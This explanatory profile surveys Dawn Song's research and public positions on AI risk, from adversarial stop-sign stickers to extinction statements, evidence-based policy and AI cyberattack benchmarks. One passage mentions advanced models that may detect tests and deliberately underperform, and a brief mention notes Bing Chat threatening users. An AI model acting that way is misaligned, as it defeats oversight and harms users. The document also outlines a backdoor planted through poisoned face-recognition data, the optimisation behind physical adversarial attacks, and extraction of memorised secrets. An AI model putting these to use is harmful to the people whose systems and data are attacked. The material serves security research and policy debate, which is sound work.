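# Dawn Song's public views on catastrophic and extreme risks from AI

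## Who is Dawn Song, and which AI dangers did she warn about before 2023?

Dawn Song is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where she co-directs the Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence. She became known for her work in computer security and later turned to the security of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Since 2023 she has also put her name to warnings of much larger harms, including a one-sentence statement on human extinction from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Before then, she mostly addressed narrower dangers, such as a car misreading a road sign or a model leaking a credit card number.

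An extreme risk, also called a catastrophic risk, is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or worse, up to human extinction. Such harm could come from misuse, where people use AI to do damage, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Someone can worry a great deal about misuse and hardly at all about loss of control. Most misuse is also far too limited to be an extreme risk, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to empty one bank account.

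Song's own words in talks and interviews are the most direct evidence of what she believes, though her interview answers depend on what she was asked. Her signature on a statement shows that she was willing to endorse it, but other people may have drafted it, and she might have worded it differently. A signature is also weak evidence of how strongly she holds a view. Her research results are mainly evidence about machines. If her group fools an image classifier with stickers, that shows the attack works and that she thought the question worth studying, but not that she expects a disaster from it.

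### Career and companies

Song studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing and spent a year in Cornell's physics doctoral programme before switching to computer science. In a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dawn Song*, she explained that she switched because a programmer can write down an idea and watch it run, without having to wait for experimentalists as a physicist with a good theory does. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley and, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*, taught at Carnegie Mellon. Her security work covers software, networks, databases, distributed systems and applied cryptography, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dawn X. Song*.

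机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese-language profile, calls Song's work on dynamic taint analysis, the subject of a 2005 paper, a classic of the field. The technique marks data from an untrusted source, tracks it while a program runs, and raises an alarm if marked data determines what the program does next. Song carried the assumption that the sender is hostile into her work on AI.

She also has a commercial interest in the problems she describes. By 2020 she had a start-up, Oasis Labs, which built technology for computing on private data and for recording on a blockchain who owns the data and how others may use it. A second company, Virtue AI, was founded in 2024. Its investor Lightspeed lists Song as a founder and board director on its page *Virtue AI*. According to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025), the company's products include automated red-teaming (attacking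 a customer's AI system to find its faults), filters that block forbidden outputs, and separate guardrails for AI agents.

In June 2026 Meta hired Song and two of her Virtue AI co-founders, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, into its Superintelligence Labs (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). Her title there was AI research vice president (Chow, *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, 2026). By early October Meta was letting go of employees it had hired from Virtue AI, which its spokesman attributed to clashing work styles (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

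Since 2024, Song has warned that AI agents are insecure while her company, Virtue AI, has sold protection against the problem. Her business interests don't make her warnings wrong, and she gave the 2018 and 2019 warnings about five years before the company existed.

### The altered stop sign

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker changes the pixels of a digital photograph too subtly for a person to notice, and the model mistakes a cat for a dog. Song and her co-authors wanted to know whether such an attack would also work on a physical object filmed from a moving car.

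That is a harder problem, for reasons Song set out to Fridman. The car approaches, so the distance and angle keep changing. The attacker can alter the sign but not the sky behind it. The change has to be strong enough for a camera to pick up, and a printer has to be able to produce it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks* turns these constraints into a single optimisation problem. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that minimises

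λ‖M·δ‖ + the average over x of J(f(x + M·δ), y\*)

Here x ranges over images of the sign under different conditions, f is the classifier, and y\* is the wrong label the attacker wants. J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. The mask M confines the alteration to chosen patches of the sign, and the first term, weighted by λ, keeps the alteration small. Another term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

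*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack that used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier misread the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, as the attackers intended, in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

Those figures are for a classifier, a model that receives a picture of a sign and names it. Self-driving cars more commonly use object detectors, which first have to find the sign in a whole street scene. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several works showing that the altered signs were not at that time dangerous to such detectors. The experiment therefore established that physical adversarial examples exist and can still work as a car drives past, but not that a vandal could use printed alterations to make a commercial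 car drive through a junction.

Fridman pressed her on this gap, and mentioned that Elon Musk had dismissed such attacks as very hard to carry out in the real world. Song replied that she was "100% confident that the attack is possible", and that whether anyone would do it was a separate question. She argued that cars already make wrong decisions with no attacker present, and that a passenger doesn't much care which kind of error it was. This is a good argument that the models are fragile, but a weaker one about attackers, since random misbehaviour is easier to produce than a chosen error at a chosen moment. She proposed combining many different sensors, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them at once.

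Her group also studied attacks on training data. In one experiment, the researchers slipped a small number of doctored images into a face recognition system's training data. Each image showed a person wearing a particular pair of glasses, and all were labeled with the same name. The system learned to identify anyone wearing those glasses as the named person. It worked normally on faces without the glasses, which is why Song considered such a backdoor almost impossible to detect by looking at the model.

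### Models that remember secrets

Security researchers call fooling a model an attack on its integrity, and extracting information from it an attack on confidentiality. Song's group and researchers from Google demonstrated the second kind with a language model trained on e-mails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The e-mails contained people's credit card and social security numbers, and an attacker could recover these numbers just by sending queries to the model.

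The group also proposed a measure of memorisation called exposure, which is based on how highly a model ranks the real secret among all possible strings of the same form. If a number from the training data ranks first among a billion candidates, the model has plainly stored it.

This attack, unlike most of the others, had a good defence. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record affects the model much. Song told Fridman that a language model trained this way performed about as well as before, and that the group's own extraction attacks stopped working. MIT Technology Review's *How malevolent machine learning could derail AI* (2019) reported that Google used the findings to protect Smart Compose, the tool that suggests text in Gmail.

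### Her warnings of 2018 and 2019

In December 2018 Song gave a plenary talk at a workshop of the US National Academies. The organisers' summary, the National Academies' *Plenary Session* (2019), paraphrases the talk and contains the most general statement of her views from this period. She argued that attackers always follow new technology and sometimes lead it. She also argued that attackers have more to gain from subverting AI as it comes to control more systems, and that misuse has more severe consequences as AI becomes more capable.

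The second of these concerns how risk changes as capabilities grow, and it is the closest the talk comes to her later concerns. She distinguished attacks on AI from the misuse of AI. Her examples of misuse were using AI to find vulnerabilities in other systems, devise attacks, choose targets for them, and automate the manipulation of people on a large scale. She also said that attacks were already appearing in the power grid and the banking system. The summary of the talk contains no estimate of how bad any of this could get, and nothing about an AI system escaping human control.

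Researchers had proposed more than 100 defences in the previous 18 months, but she thought none was sufficient. Strong attackers who adapted to a defence could easily get round it, she said, and combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one. When an audience member asked why the field concentrated on attacks instead of the underlying flaw, she said that deep learning systems were not learning the right representations, but that the approach currently worked for vision tasks.

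Three months later she repeated this warning to a business audience at EmTech Digital in San Francisco. "It's a big problem," she said of adversarial machine learning, and called for people to come together to fix it. The harms MIT Technology Review described in its account were leaked card numbers and misled cars. The article also discusses military uses, though mainly in describing a Pentagon research programme on AI that resists deception.

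Song returned to the point about attackers in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a talk to an AI safety audience. She introduced herself as coming from a security background and asked her listeners to consider AI "in the presence of attackers".

### The Fridman interview of 2020

Early in the two-hour interview, Fridman asked Song which security vulnerability worried her most, and she answered that it was people. Engineers can patch software but can't upgrade people, she said, so attacks were moving from machines to their users. Her examples were phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password or wiring money, and deepfakes and fake news that manipulate what people believe. She expected all of these to become more severe. Her group was working on a chatbot that would watch a conversation for signs of fraud and test a stranger who claimed to be a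 relative by asking questions.

When asked whether companies could hope that their real AI systems were harder to attack than a laboratory model, Song called that "wishful thinking". Her students and collaborators had sent queries to Google Translate, used the answers to train an imitation of it, and searched for adversarial examples on the imitation. Some of these examples also worked on Google Translate itself. In one, changing six degrees Fahrenheit to seven in an English sentence produced a German translation that gave the temperature as 21 degrees Celsius.

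She was more hopeful about ordinary software. She spoke of an "era of formally verified systems", meaning systems with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a stated specification. She cautioned that a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, so the system can still fall to another kind of attack.

A long part of the conversation was about privacy. Song argued that society had not settled who owns personal data, and that clear property rights in data might help economic growth, as rights in land and houses had. Her argument was closely related to the business of Oasis Labs, which she described in the interview as building a platform for a "responsible data economy".

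Song also talked about wanting to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning highly autonomous AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people. She called program synthesis, or getting computers to write their own programs, "the perfect playground" for working towards it. She saw no reason in principle why computers could not learn to program, since humans do. She said she had moved from security into machine learning because she believed at the time that the purpose of her life was to build intelligent machines. When Fridman asked whether the United States and China could avoid an AI arms race, she said she believed they would collaborate, because science has no borders and academic research is public.

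She did not mention extinction, loss of control or any other long-run danger from AGI in the conversation. Fridman didn't ask about one, so her silence is weak evidence that she had no such worry. It is better evidence that these dangers were not her top concern, since she didn't raise them when asked an open question about what worried her most, or during a long discussion of intelligent machines.

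### Papers on values

In 2020, Song also co-wrote *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* with six others. The first author, Dan Hendrycks, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later co-founded the Center for AI Safety. The paper introduced a test of whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday right and wrong, and found the models' ability promising but incomplete.

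This is work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. Song was therefore close to that research community nearly three years before the extinction statement. It is harder to say how much of the motivation was hers. The paper's first author has a strong and lasting interest in the subject, and a test of moral knowledge can appeal to people who want a less offensive chatbot as well as to those worried about human survival.

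## What has she signed about extreme risk, and how likely does she think it is?

In May 2023 Song signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

By signing, Song endorsed making the risk of extinction from AI a priority. The sentence doesn't include a probability, a date, an account of how extinction would happen, or a proposal for any particular law. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or one in two. They might be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen, or of an AI system that nobody can switch off. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared that concern.

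The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared how much attention the risks deserve, not how large they are. The organisers checked each signature by e-mail or personal contact and listed Song among the notable names as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy.

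Seventeen months later, in her talk *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future* (2024), Song reminded her audience that many of them had signed the statement. She took the statement to mean that "yes, we need to mitigate risks", but added that it was important to do so "while fostering innovation".

### The paper with Bengio and Hinton

In October 2023, Song was the fourth of 24 authors on a much more detailed text, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, headed the list. The journal Science published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues called it a consensus paper, and nothing in it shows which passages Song wrote.

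Bengio and colleagues start with harms that were already happening, such as misinformation and discrimination by algorithms. They say more capable AI could worsen social injustice and weaken people's shared understanding of reality. It could also help criminals and terrorists operate on a large scale, and give a few powerful actors the means for automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. In the worst outcomes they describe, people lose control of autonomous systems, which could lead to a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They argue that society doesn't have to choose between addressing present and future harms, since the two often share causes and remedies.

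Their best-known demand was that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, though this is a share of papers, not of spending.

Part of this money would go to making AI reliably safe, including work on robustness, since AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations. The 2023 version lists adversarial inputs as one such situation, and Song's altered stop sign is an example of such an input. The rest would pay for better ways to test models, assess risks and defend against AI-enabled attacks.

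They wanted governments to require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to register key information about their systems and report incidents. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and monitor supercomputer use. Outside auditors would get on-site access from the start of a model's development, including access to its internal workings and the ability to train it further. Developers would be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

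The Science version added that developers should have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical device companies already do this. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't reliably show that the model is unable to, because the ability may surface in a slightly different setting or after further training. Bengio and colleagues therefore put the burden of proving that powerful new systems are safe on the developer.

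They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict what those systems may do on their own, and halt development if worrying abilities appear. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and would relax if progress slowed. They also asked regulators to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

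### Other joint statements

Song also signed the first three statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between mainly Western and Chinese scientists. At the first, near Oxford in October 2023, the participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024, they recommended a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, according to IDAIS. This is one of the most restrictive proposals Song has signed. In Venice in September 2024, the signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on how to handle an AI emergency.

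A year later she signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit under any circumstances. The organisers gave examples, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, but did not ask signatories to endorse any specific prohibition, so Song's signature does not show which ones she supports.

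Song sat on the expert planning committee for the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an agreed list of research priorities in AI safety, and on the steering committee for its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The 2026 document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its lead writers included Casper and Mindermann. Its priorities range from child safety and the reliability of AI agents to biological weapons and loss of control. Because it covers research and makes no policy demands, people who disagree about regulation can support it.

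In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute's newsletter listed Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all signed earlier statements with Song, among the notable signatories. It didn't list Song, but it included only a few of the almost 65,000 signatories, so the omission is very weak evidence that she didn't sign.

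Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao appear with her on most of these lists. People sign more readily when trusted colleagues already have, so her many signatures are not fully independent evidence. Still, she kept endorsing such warnings for more than two years after the extinction statement, and some of the later ones asked for much more.

### How likely does she think it is?

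Song gave no probability of catastrophe in her October 2024 talk, and none of the joint texts described here contains one. Bengio and colleagues came closest to giving a date when they wrote that people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next". This forecast is about AI's capabilities, and a person could accept it and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

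In the talk, Song said AI researchers had no consensus on which risks to put first, "if or when they will materialize", or who should be responsible for dealing with them. She gave no forecast and didn't say which side she found more convincing.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), the proposal that she presented in the talk, stated that the models of the time might not have devastating consequences, but that "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" were likely to emerge in the near future. Song is the last of its 17 authors. The proposal was written in September 2024, so it is weak evidence of how she would judge the models of 2026. This July, Casper and Mindermann reported that AI had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse.

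A revised version of the proposal, published in Science in July 2025, sorts risks by the strength of the evidence. Following an international scientific report led by Bengio, Song and her co-authors counted scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias and privacy violations among the harms AI already causes. They put large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a second group, for which the evidence was partial though possibly growing. They noted that experts make very different predictions about this second group, and made none of their own.

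From what Song has signed, we can infer at most that she thinks the risk of extinction from AI is large enough to deserve attention alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so any specific probability attributed to her would be a guess.

### The proposal for evidence-based policy

Song's talk was mostly about what governments should do while experts disagree. She said about 120 AI bills were before the US Congress and about 600 were before the states. Researchers had just fought over one of them, California's SB 1047, which was meant to reduce severe risks from the most capable models. She argued that ad hoc regulation could have bad consequences and might even waste the chance "to avert disastrous outcomes".

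Bommasani and colleagues set out five priorities:

1. Researchers should study the whole range of AI risks, from scams and discrimination to extreme risks, and measure how much AI adds to each.
2. Developers should disclose more about how they design and build their models. Many did so voluntarily, but Song said that this was "not sufficient" and that she wanted regulation to standardise it.
3. Society needs early warning. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities in the laboratory, and people would report actual misuse after release.
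4. Researchers should look for ways of building AI that offer stronger guarantees of safety, and society should strengthen its own defences, for example by securing its computers.
5. The AI community should overcome its divisions through joint research and regular debate.

Before this list, the authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". That sentence drew the most criticism. They also described strong regulation to mitigate extreme risks as one extreme position and no regulation as the other.

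This is hard to reconcile with what Song had signed that spring. In March she endorsed a ban on developing certain kinds of AI, and in May she co-wrote a call for governments to prepare to license and halt the most dangerous systems. She may have become more cautious about regulation after the fight over SB 1047, or she may have accepted different compromises with different co-authors. Or she may have seen no conflict, because most of the severe measures in the May paper would also take effect only if there were evidence of dangerous capabilities.

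### Marginal risk

The first priority depends on the idea of marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond what was already possible without it. Bommasani and colleagues suggested internet search engines as one point of comparison.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people without scientific training try to work out how to make a poison. With only a search engine, 10 of them arrive at a workable plan, and 14 do if they also have an AI model. The marginal risk comes from the additional 4, because the other 10 would have managed without the model.

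If a better model raises the total from 14 to 40, the number of extra plans rises from 4 to 30. This is why Song said researchers have to keep repeating the analysis as models improve. But if shops check who buys the ingredients, and only one planner in ten gets past them, those 30 extra plans lead to 3 extra poisons. The same defence stops most of the planners who never used AI.

Marginal risk is a useful measure for misuse, where people can cause the harm with or without AI. Song's group has applied it to cyberattacks. It is less useful for harms that only AI could cause, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control. Existing tools such as search engines have never done this, so the baseline is roughly zero, nearly all of the risk is marginal, and subtracting the baseline doesn't make the risk any easier to estimate.

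### Can policy wait for the evidence?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Their disagreement with Song was fairly friendly. They thanked her for discussions, and Krueger had been her co-author on the paper with Bengio and Hinton.

They argued that a clean record proves little about a harm that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. AI companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies have shown how an industry can delay regulation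 for decades by calling for more research.

Casper and colleagues distinguished between rules that limit what developers may do with AI and rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accepted that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argued that it doesn't justify postponing a reporting requirement, because governments get better evidence from such reports.

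Song was closer to her critics on this point than the dispute suggests, since she had already called for regulation on transparency. For severe harms, Bommasani and colleagues relied on early warning and on responses agreed in advance. They wanted the AI community to draw up a blueprint of suitable policies for possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific ability. Researchers and officials might agree today, for instance, that a developer must withhold any model that helps amateurs make a pathogen. People who disagree about when such a model will appear, or whether one ever will, can all support the rule because it has little downside if it never takes effect. Governments could then act quickly without first settling that disagreement.

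It's a sensible way to get agreement, but one weakness is that the authors did not fill in the blueprint. They listed four milestones for doing so, which Casper and colleagues called "unworkably vague". The first milestone was a taxonomy of risks, and a detailed one already existed.

The more serious weakness is that an early warning system may fail to detect the danger. Song and her co-authors had written in the Science paper that tests can miss dangerous abilities, and that advanced systems might behave differently when tested. Casper and Mindermann now describe AI abilities and behaviours that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A rule that takes effect when a model fails a test is of little use if the model can detect the test and perform below its ability.

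Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the proposal's authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. They did not count Song among the five, although the proposal listed only her Berkeley affiliation and she had declared in May that she was president of Oasis Labs. The version in Science discloses her positions at Oasis Labs and Virtue AI. Virtue AI sells safety testing, so it would probably gain from a law requiring such testing. Her business interests don't obviously favour delay.

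In that version, Song and her co-authors also moved closer to their critics' position. They dropped the sentence about a high evidentiary standard and acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They urged governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and give legal protection to outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They kept the idea of agreeing on responses in advance.

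Song's proposals differ on who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence stays unclear. Her 2024 paper with Bengio and Hinton puts it on developers, who may not go ahead with a powerful system unless they can show it is safe enough. The evidence-based proposal, as she first presented it, has governments hold back from their most drastic measures unless they can show strong evidence of danger.

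## Why does she rank cybersecurity among the biggest AI risks?

Song ranks cybersecurity high among AI risks because people already attack computers every day, and AI is making those attacks cheaper. She gave a five-minute talk on the subject in February 2025, *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*, and a fuller one in November, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*. In both, she said she strongly believed cybersecurity would be "one of the biggest AI risk domains". She didn't call it the biggest or compare it with biological weapons or loss of control. Both talks were about the field she knows best, which may have influenced the ranking.

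### Her argument

Few people want to cause a pandemic, but thieves and spies have many reasons to break into computers, and Song points out that their attacks already cause huge damage. AI could add to that damage just by helping these existing attackers.

AI helps attackers by lowering the cost of an attack. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a survey with Song as its last author, reasons that attackers strike only when they expect to gain more than they spend. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on a small clinic has a one in a hundred chance of bringing in $10,000. The attack is worth $100 on average, so an attacker who would have to spend $500 on skilled labour leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the clinic and thousands of others like it become targets.

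AI also helps defenders, often through the same abilities that help attackers. A model that finds flaws in a company's own software can find them in someone else's, and Song calls such pairs of uses "equivalence classes". Developers can't easily remove the abilities that help attackers, because the same coding and reasoning skills make a model useful to programmers.

Song thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, because attackers need only one flaw that works while defenders have to fix all of them. Guo and colleagues add that attackers can put up with unreliable tools, since they can try again if an AI-assisted attack fails. Defenders have to check an AI-written patch before they use it, because a wrong one may break the system it was meant to protect.

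In the survey, Guo and colleagues also worry that attackers and defenders who use AI to study the same program may find different flaws, because AI models search partly at random. They offer this only as a hypothesis. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers fix 80, an attacker who finds five of the original 100 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one that has not been fixed. If both sides mostly find the same flaws, the advantage goes to whoever searches first, which could be the defender.

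A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and Song cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to install one because they have to test it and resolve conflicts with other software. A few very old machines could raise that average, so a typical patch may arrive much sooner, but the old machines are still open to attack. Finding bugs faster also adds to the backlog of fixes. In March 2026 three security leaders, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, 2026).

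### How her assessment changed in 2025

In February 2025 Song said that AI could help with social engineering (manipulating people), but that "it still has limited capabilities" for attacking machines. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the survey, which came out two months later. They divided attacks into seven stages and graded AI's effect on each, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use in the real world. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, while AI-driven attacks on people were already happening on a large scale. They cited increases of 135% in social engineering and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused them.

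AI had helped defenders least with installing patches, the step where Song sees the longest delay. Guo and colleagues found no work on using AI for this step.

In November, Song repeated the survey's prediction that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. By then she had changed her mind about how good AI was at attacking software. In July, the Science version of her policy proposal still listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence, but in November she said that AI's cybersecurity abilities had increased "drastically" within months. Her evidence came mostly from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

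### BountyBench and CyberGym

Both benchmarks test AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Song co-wrote with a mostly Stanford team, uses 40 real bug bounties from 25 systems. Bug bounties are rewards that developers offer to outsiders who report flaws. The agents had to detect, exploit and patch the flaws. Song said that agents could earn tens of thousands of dollars this way. That sum reflects what the flaws were worth to the developers, which may differ from what a criminal could make from them.

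*CyberGym*, which Song's own group built, is much larger, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). An agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired software, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The agent succeeds only if the input crashes the unrepaired version and not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

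Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded on about 18% of the flaws. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, succeeded on about 28% with one try at each flaw and about 67% with 30 tries. The flaws must have varied a great deal in difficulty, because a 28% chance on every try would have solved nearly all of them within 30 tries. The model failed on about a third even after 30 tries, but repetition still more than doubled its score, and attackers can also try many times.

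Song's agents also found 35 zero-days (34 by Wang and colleagues' count), which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. The agents found them in software that automated tools had been testing for a long time, and a search often cost only a few dollars. Developers had patched 10 of the flaws when Wang and colleagues wrote up the results.

These scores are now out of date. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports the April 2026 result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the security company TrendAI (2026) reports the leading scores in August.

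| Date | Model or system | Flaws reproduced | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one try | about 28% | Song |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 tries | about 67% | Song |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | Tech Jack Solutions |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | TrendAI |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's own system | about 97% | TrendAI |

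The rows are not strictly comparable, because companies run the test with their own supporting software. TrendAI credited its lead to the system around the model, not to a better model. This difference in software matters for ranking models, but less for Song's argument, since attackers can build supporting software too.

CyberGym has little room left to measure further progress. By July 2026, models were becoming too capable for hacking tests generally, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). CyberGym also covers only flaws in how C and C++ programs handle memory, which make up more than 70% of severe flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. It tests whether models can crash a program, which is only one part of an attack.

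Song's group has since built a harder test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 920 tasks, an agent must find a flaw without being given a description, demonstrate it and repair it. The best model, GPT-5.4, did so in 65.9% of tasks on a budget of $10 and 90 minutes per task. When the researchers supplied the flaw, the three newest models they tested wrote working patches 83% to 87% of the time.

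This is fairly good news for defenders, because AI can usually patch a flaw once they know about it. But some of the patches only stopped the crash and left the underlying flaw, so people still have to review them. In about two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes, its patch did not fix the flaw the researchers had in mind, which suggests it had usually found a different one. This fits the hypothesis that attackers and defenders will find different flaws, although the comparison here is between an AI agent and older testing tools.

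Longer runs, which cost more, also produce more successful attacks, at least with the best models. On ExploitGym, another benchmark that Song has promoted, extending the time limit from two hours to six raised Mythos Preview's successes from 127 to 204, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the centre she co-directs. The older Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off near 15 successes within half an hour.

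### Her forecast and the events of 2026

A month before her November talk, Song co-wrote a World Economic Forum article that left the outcome more open. Walden, Chua and Song wrote in *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world* that AI is often better at patching than at developing attacks, and that the result would depend on whether attackers or defenders adopted it faster. They thought attackers had the lead because bureaucracy and old procedures slow defenders down, but that AGI might cut patching time from months to days. This is compatible with her forecast, which covered only the near term. The talk is better evidence of what Song herself expects, because the article is a joint text and one of her co-authors was a senior official at Singapore's cybersecurity agency.

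AI became much better at attacking computer systems. In April 2026 Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder simulations. By December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, had solved the hardest, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did it without human help in every completed run. AISI had disabled their safeguards, so the result measures their capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

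OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reported in September that some security experts thought the alarm had gone too far, arguing that organisations could largely control the threat with established security measures. The April simulation gives them some support, since that network was weakly defended, but the December one counts against them. Their point doesn't contradict Song's, because she doubts that organisations will put defences in place quickly enough.

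Project Glasswing was close to an experiment on her question. It gave a few large American technology firms early access to Mythos Preview, much as Guo and colleagues had recommended a year earlier for defenders and new models. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The American firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws disclosed.

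Mosk also found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. However, the number exploited did not change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by 60% without any reduction in attacks. The firms did find and fix many flaws before attackers used them, which is a gain.

That is evidence against the simplest version of Song's forecast, in which finding more flaws leads to more attacks. But it is about how fast some of the world's richest defenders fix their own products, not how fast customers install the fixes. Guo and colleagues had expected defenders with few resources to benefit least in the short term.

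*AISN #84*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, described an unusually high number of serious risks and incidents in October, with AI playing a significant role in many of them (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some experts called the month "Black October". Part of the news was that governments and companies were rushing to fix flaws that AI had revealed, which is alarming but also how defence is supposed to work.

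Song was right that AI would rapidly get better at attacking software. It is still unclear whether attackers have gained more than defenders overall. Her forecast is most plausible for organisations like hospitals, which rely on other people's software and are slow to update it. An open letter with more than 100 signatories also listed hospitals among those that could soon be at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*, 2026).

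### Software proved secure from the start

Song accepts that AI can help defenders find and patch flaws, but she thinks the most effective defence will ultimately be software that is "secure by construction". Developers would use AI to write programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs are secure. She was already enthusiastic about this approach, called formal verification, in 2020. It would remove the attacker's main advantage, because a proof covers every possible input and defenders would no longer have to find flaws one at a time.

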